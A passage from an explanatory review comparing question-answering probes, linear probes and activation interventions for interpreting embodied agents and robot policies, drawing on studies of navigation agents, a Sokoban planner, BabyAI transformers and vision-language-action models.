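However, the simulator records the room, not how the agent represents it. Suppose an agent's state always encodes red chairs in the way one would expect for blue ones. A decoder trained on the true colours would learn to translate this code to "red", so even a perfect score would not reveal the unusual encoding. A simulator can at least produce cases where a reasonable belief is false. If the program recolours a chair from red to blue while the agent is facing the wall, everything the agent has seen still supports "red", so a decoder that reads the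 agent's memory should answer "red".

### What it would take to question a robot policy

The targets in the studies of LatentQA and activation oracles were all language models. An activation oracle starts as a copy of its target, so the recorded vectors have the right length and the oracle already represents words in a similar way. A robot's recurrent state generally has a different length and does not represent words as the decoder does, so rescaling it would not help. Questioning a robot's policy this way would first require a trained projector, like the prefix generator that Zhu and colleagues placed in front of their frozen T5, to convert the state into vectors the decoder can use.

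Decoding a different model's activations is difficult even when both models are language models. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six categories, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama decoder. If the policy is built on a pretrained language model, the decoder could start as a copy of that model and avoid much of the problem.

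The training questions would also have to change. Most of the examples for activation oracles came from ordinary text, which is plentiful and supplies the answers itself. The nearest equivalent for a robot is its log of camera frames, joint positions and actions. An oracle could learn to describe what the robot did a few seconds before or after the activations were recorded, with the log supplying the answers. Answers about objects out of view would have to come from a simulator or a second set of cameras in a real room. An oracle trained in simulation and then used on a physical robot would read activations unlike those in its training, and researchers would still need some rooms with known contents to measure how often it was wrong.

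## Questions compared with direct inspection of activations

Das and colleagues gave as one of their main reasons for questioning agents that people can interpret answers more easily than continuous vectors. They did not test this on readers, and it is only partly true. Nobody could tell from the 1,024 numbers in SimCore's state that the green object is a bed. But researchers who inspect activations directly convert the numbers into a label, a floor plan or a set of arrows on a board, which can be as easy to understand as the word "bed".

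An answer doesn't show where in the agent's internal state the information is or whether the agent's actions depend on it, but direct inspection of its activations can address both questions.

### Finding a direction and changing it

A researcher looking for the colour of a chair in an agent's state would usually begin with a linear probe. If the chair is always red or blue, the probe needs only a single vector of weights, $w$. This vector defines a direction in state space, and moving the state $h$ along it raises the probe's score for red.

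Training the same probe on different layers shows where the property is easiest to decode. A penalty on the size of the probe's weights can narrow the search to individual units, because it favors probes that use fewer units.

The researcher can then change the state and let the agent continue from the altered version:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the agent now behaves as it would with a red chair, its behaviour depends on something along that direction. Almost any disturbance can alter what a network does, so the experiment also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

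Only this kind of intervention, which Allchin also used, can show whether the agent acts on the information as well as storing it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a test of whether a network uses a property. They removed the property from the activations of BERT, a Google language model that predicts words in sentences, and measured how much worse it performed.

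Removing a single direction $w$ means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Now $w^\top h' = 0$ for every input, so the probe with weights $w$ always gives the same output. A new probe might still detect the property along other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained another probe on the altered activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always predicting the most common class.

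The control was to remove the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in its input. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common class | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
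|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could decode phrase boundaries well from BERT's activations, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less clear than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful.

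Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how important that property was for the task. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence about probes in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a property can be decodable without being used.

"Not used" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before BERT's final prediction, and they suggest that an earlier part of the network may use phrase boundaries. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

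Researchers would have to remove the information from an embodied agent's state at every time step, since the next camera frame could restore it. Removing colour information from SimCore's state would probably not stop the agent from collecting rewards, but it should make the agent's predictions of future frames worse. Anyone who claims that an agent uses a piece of information therefore has to specify which output it is used for.

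### Collisions and maps in the memory of blind agents

The navigation agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* have no camera and receive only the coordinates of a goal and their own position and heading. They learn by reinforcement learning to reach the goal in digital replicas of real houses. In unfamiliar houses, they succeeded 95.1% of the time. They scored 62.9% on a measure that also accounts for path length, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

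The agents also lack a collision sensor, but a linear classifier could detect from their LSTM state whether the last action had led to a collision. Its accuracy was 98%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a penalty on the weights, ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy. A question-answering probe might do equally well on "Did you just hit a wall?", but it would not identify those ten units. The classifier does not show that the agents use these units to steer, although the agents' habit of following walls makes this plausible.

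Another experiment tested whether the agents use their memory by rebuilding the state from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agents almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the state covered about 1,000 steps. Agents trained with memory limited to 256 steps also did worse than agents without a limit, so the suddenness of the memory loss cannot fully explain the result. The experiment shows that the agents need old information, but it does not identify which information.

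The memory transplant described earlier is more specific. A second agent, starting with the first agent's final memory, scored 85.0% on the same journey. With an empty memory, or one produced by an untrained network along the same path, it scored 13 points lower, or about 72%. The second agent beat the first by 22 points when given the transplanted memory, so roughly 9 of those points came from something else. The remaining 13 are good evidence that the memory contained information about the house that another navigator could learn to use.

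A separate decoder also drew floor plans from the memory. The overlap between the predicted and actual free space averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Part of this accuracy came from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like. When an agent followed one wall, for instance, the decoder added a parallel wall to make a corridor. The memories were also selective, since a decoder that predicted the agent's past positions made larger errors on detours than on the rest of the path.

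The same analysis found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. The paper conjectures that sight lets an agent solve the task more simply.

### Board layouts in a blindfolded transformer

In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on a million demonstrations to predict the next action in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". A "blindfolded" version received the instruction, the initial board and the actions so far, but not the intermediate boards. During training, it also received the final board half of the time.

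The probe had to reconstruct the current board from the activations at the latest action. It had two layers, so it was not strictly linear. The table's first column gives accuracy and the others give mean average precision, a score out of 100 that weights every class equally even though most squares are empty.

| | Agent's location | Object types, whole board | Object colours, whole board | Object types near the agent | Object colours near the agent |
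|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the initial board | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Untrained network | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Blindfolded, no instructions | 88.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 62.0 | 40.9 |
| Blindfolded, with instructions | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

The location result is impressive because the model had to work out where it was from its own moves. The whole-board scores are weaker than they look, because most of the board never changes and the model would have scored higher by repeating the initial board it was given. The scores for the squares near the agent are better evidence that the model's representation was up to date.

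Without instructions, the score for all colours fell almost to that of an untrained network. The model needed to distinguish colours only when an instruction mentioned them. Guo and colleagues' teleport experiment showed a similar pattern.

The evidence that the transformer used its reconstructed board is behavioural. In the one-room version, the blindfolded model completed tasks almost as well as a model that received every board. It could hardly have done so without tracking its position, but this does not show that it relied on the representation the probe found.

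### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded representations from an agent's activations and then changed them. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets. It sees the whole board, so it is not strictly embodied, but it also was trained by reinforcement learning and chooses its moves from a recurrent state. It has no separate component for predicting the results of its actions.

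The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each property had five classes, the four directions and "never". They got the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

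A probe for one square had only 160 weights, 32 for each class. It did far better than a probe on the raw board, so the agent's network must have done most of the computation needed to predict its future moves. Including the neighbouring squares barely helped, which shows that the information about a square was stored at the matching position in the network. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

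When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the plan decoded from its state predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as its plans became decodable.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make it take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route:

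$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the state at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for class $k$. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates, in percent, over 200 levels of each type.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
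| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of similar length sometimes worked too, and their success varied greatly between sets, so a high success rate alone would have been hard to interpret. The probe vectors did much better in every layer, most clearly for the box's route in layer 3. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the agent did not simply avoid the marked squares.

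The evidence is stronger than in the other embodied studies because the researchers intervened using vectors from the probe. A question-answering decoder could answer "Which way will you push this box?", but it does not give researchers a single vector for "left" to add to the state.

### Robot policies that ignore what they encode

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. They usually combine a pretrained vision-language model with a module that generates movements. Three studies from October 2026 examined what happens to information inside these models.

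In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoded instructions govern a robot's actions. They used LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to put a named grocery item in a basket. They left the scene unchanged but changed the instruction to name another item that was visible and within reach. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each item. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images.

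| Setting | Policy | Newly named item | Original item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The policies had apparently learned which item went with which scene. All four succeeded in more than 98% of the simulated trials with the original instructions, so their ordinary success rates hid the problem. Language still had some effect on them, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9%.

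Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 could still identify the newly named item almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the probes received activations averaged over the words of the instruction, including the item's name. All the instructions also followed the same template, with only 60 combinations of scene and item in simulation and 36 on the physical robot. The probes therefore show that the policy retained the name, but not that the information reached the module that generates movements.

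Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to that module through its attention. The instruction accounted for about 26% to 28% in π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks and 10% on the physical robot. The instruction could still have a large influence despite its small share, since a single word should be enough to select an item. They also found that fine-tuning on robot tasks made the activations vary more with the scene and less with the named item. They do not claim that either finding explains the failure.

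The most convincing part of the study changes the instruction, an intervention on the input that needs no probe. Suppose a question-answering probe correctly identified milk as the object named in the instruction while the arm picked up the ketchup. That answer would be accurate about what the policy encoded, but anyone who used it to predict the robot's behaviour would be wrong.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, intervened inside the movement modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Their method, activation patching, runs a policy once with the correct instruction and once with a corrupted one. It then repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the activation at one layer $\ell$ with the activation from the correct run:

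$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

$M$ is the error in the policy's output, measured against a demonstration of the task. If the replacement greatly reduces the error, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi also used a faster gradient-based approximation. It agreed closely with the exact method for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so a faster substitute for an intervention needs to be checked on each model.

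Naming an object that was not in the scene had relatively little effect on either policy, which fits the failures that Jiang and colleagues found. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions hardly changed the overall geometry of the activations but had some of the largest effects on the output. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that their experiments measure whether language influences the movement, not whether the policy interprets the instruction correctly.

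An intervention can also improve behaviour without showing what the altered direction means. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on a robot policy's activations to tell successful runs from failed ones, then added the classifiers' directions to the activations during new runs. On 15 simulated tasks, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2% for the policy π0.5 and from 35.4% to 55.4% for another, Cosmos Policy.

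Lei and colleagues warn that a direction that predicts an outcome does not necessarily cause it. If these directions simply represented failure, moving the activations away from failure should always help, but the researchers did not assume this. They chose the strength for each task by trial, and tried the opposite sign when the first one only made the policy worse.

### What each method requires and provides

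| | Question-answering probe | Linear probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified in advance | Question templates and the possible answers | One property and its classes | What to change, where, and which behaviour to measure |
| Labels needed | Correct answers to many questions | Correct values of the property | Often the probe's labels, plus a measure of behaviour |
| Risk that the decoder does the work | High, since it can combine and transform information | Lower, but it can still memorise | Low, but the change may disrupt the agent in other ways |
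| Location of the information | Not given by the answer | A direction, and often a layer or units | The places where a change affects behaviour |
| Evidence of use | None | None | Yes, for the behaviour measured |
| Range of properties | Many, within the templates | One per probe | Usually one per experiment |
| Who can read the result | Anyone | Anyone for a label or map, specialists for the weights | Anyone for the behaviour, specialists for the cause |

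The range of possible questions is a stronger argument for question-answering than the readability of the answers, because one trained decoder handles every question template. Direct inspection also requires researchers to choose in advance which properties to look for. Bush and colleagues, for example, had to guess that the Sokoban agent plans square by square.

Readable answers can also hide uncertainty and errors. A one-word answer looks the same whether the decoder gave it a probability of 90% or 30%, and activation oracles can give wrong answers in fluent English. The arrows on a Sokoban board are easier to check because a missing arrow leaves a visible gap in the route.

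Intervention is the only method in the table that provides evidence that an agent uses the information, but a negative result is hard to interpret because the change may have been too small or the agent may have kept a second copy of the information elsewhere. Interventions on robots also take a long time, since each one requires complete runs of a task.

### "Is the chair near the table?"

To see how the methods differ, suppose an agent has explored a corridor with a chair and a table, each at either the left or the right end. The chair is near the table if both are at the same end. Let the agent's state contain the chair's position $c$ and the table's position $t$, with $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right. Then the answer to "Is the chair near the table?" is "yes" exactly when $c \times t = 1$.

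A question-answering probe could learn to answer perfectly whether the chair is near the table if it had a template for that question. The 2020 decoder had no such template, since its nearness questions asked for a colour or a shape. A perfect score over many corridors would show that the agent's state holds enough information to determine the answer, but not that the agent had worked it out, because the decoder could have compared the two positions itself.

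A linear probe for nearness would fail because it can only compute a weighted sum of $c$ and $t$, and no weighted sum gives the right answer for all four arrangements. Ordinary training would leave it predicting a probability of 50% for every arrangement. But separate linear probes for the chair's position and the table's position would both succeed. Together, these results would show that the state contains both positions along fixed directions, but that a linear probe cannot read nearness from it.

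An intervention needs a behaviour that depends on the answer. Suppose the agent has learned to leave by a green door if the chair and table are together and by a blue door if they are apart. A researcher could use the probes' directions to reverse the chair's position in the agent's state. If the agent switched doors, its choice would depend on that position. If the researcher then reversed the table's position too, the objects would again be together or apart as they were at first, so the agent should return to its original door. This pattern would be strong evidence that the agent compares the positions when it chooses a door, which neither probe could establish.

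If both doors gave the agent the same reward, these changes might not affect its choice. But its state would still contain the positions, and the question-answering probe would still be right.

Researchers can also use these methods to check one another. With little effort, they can use questions to search many facts for those that the state might contain, then use linear probes to suggest where to intervene. Lei and colleagues used their classifiers to choose where to intervene because testing every possible location in a robot policy would have taken too many runs.

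Researchers can use the question-answering decoder to check an intervention for side effects. Reversing the chair's position should change the answer to "Is the chair near the table?" but not the answer to "What is the color of the chair?" If both answers change, the intervention altered more than they intended. If the agent switches doors but the decoder still gives the old answer, the decoder probably uses a different copy of the information from the one that guides the agent.
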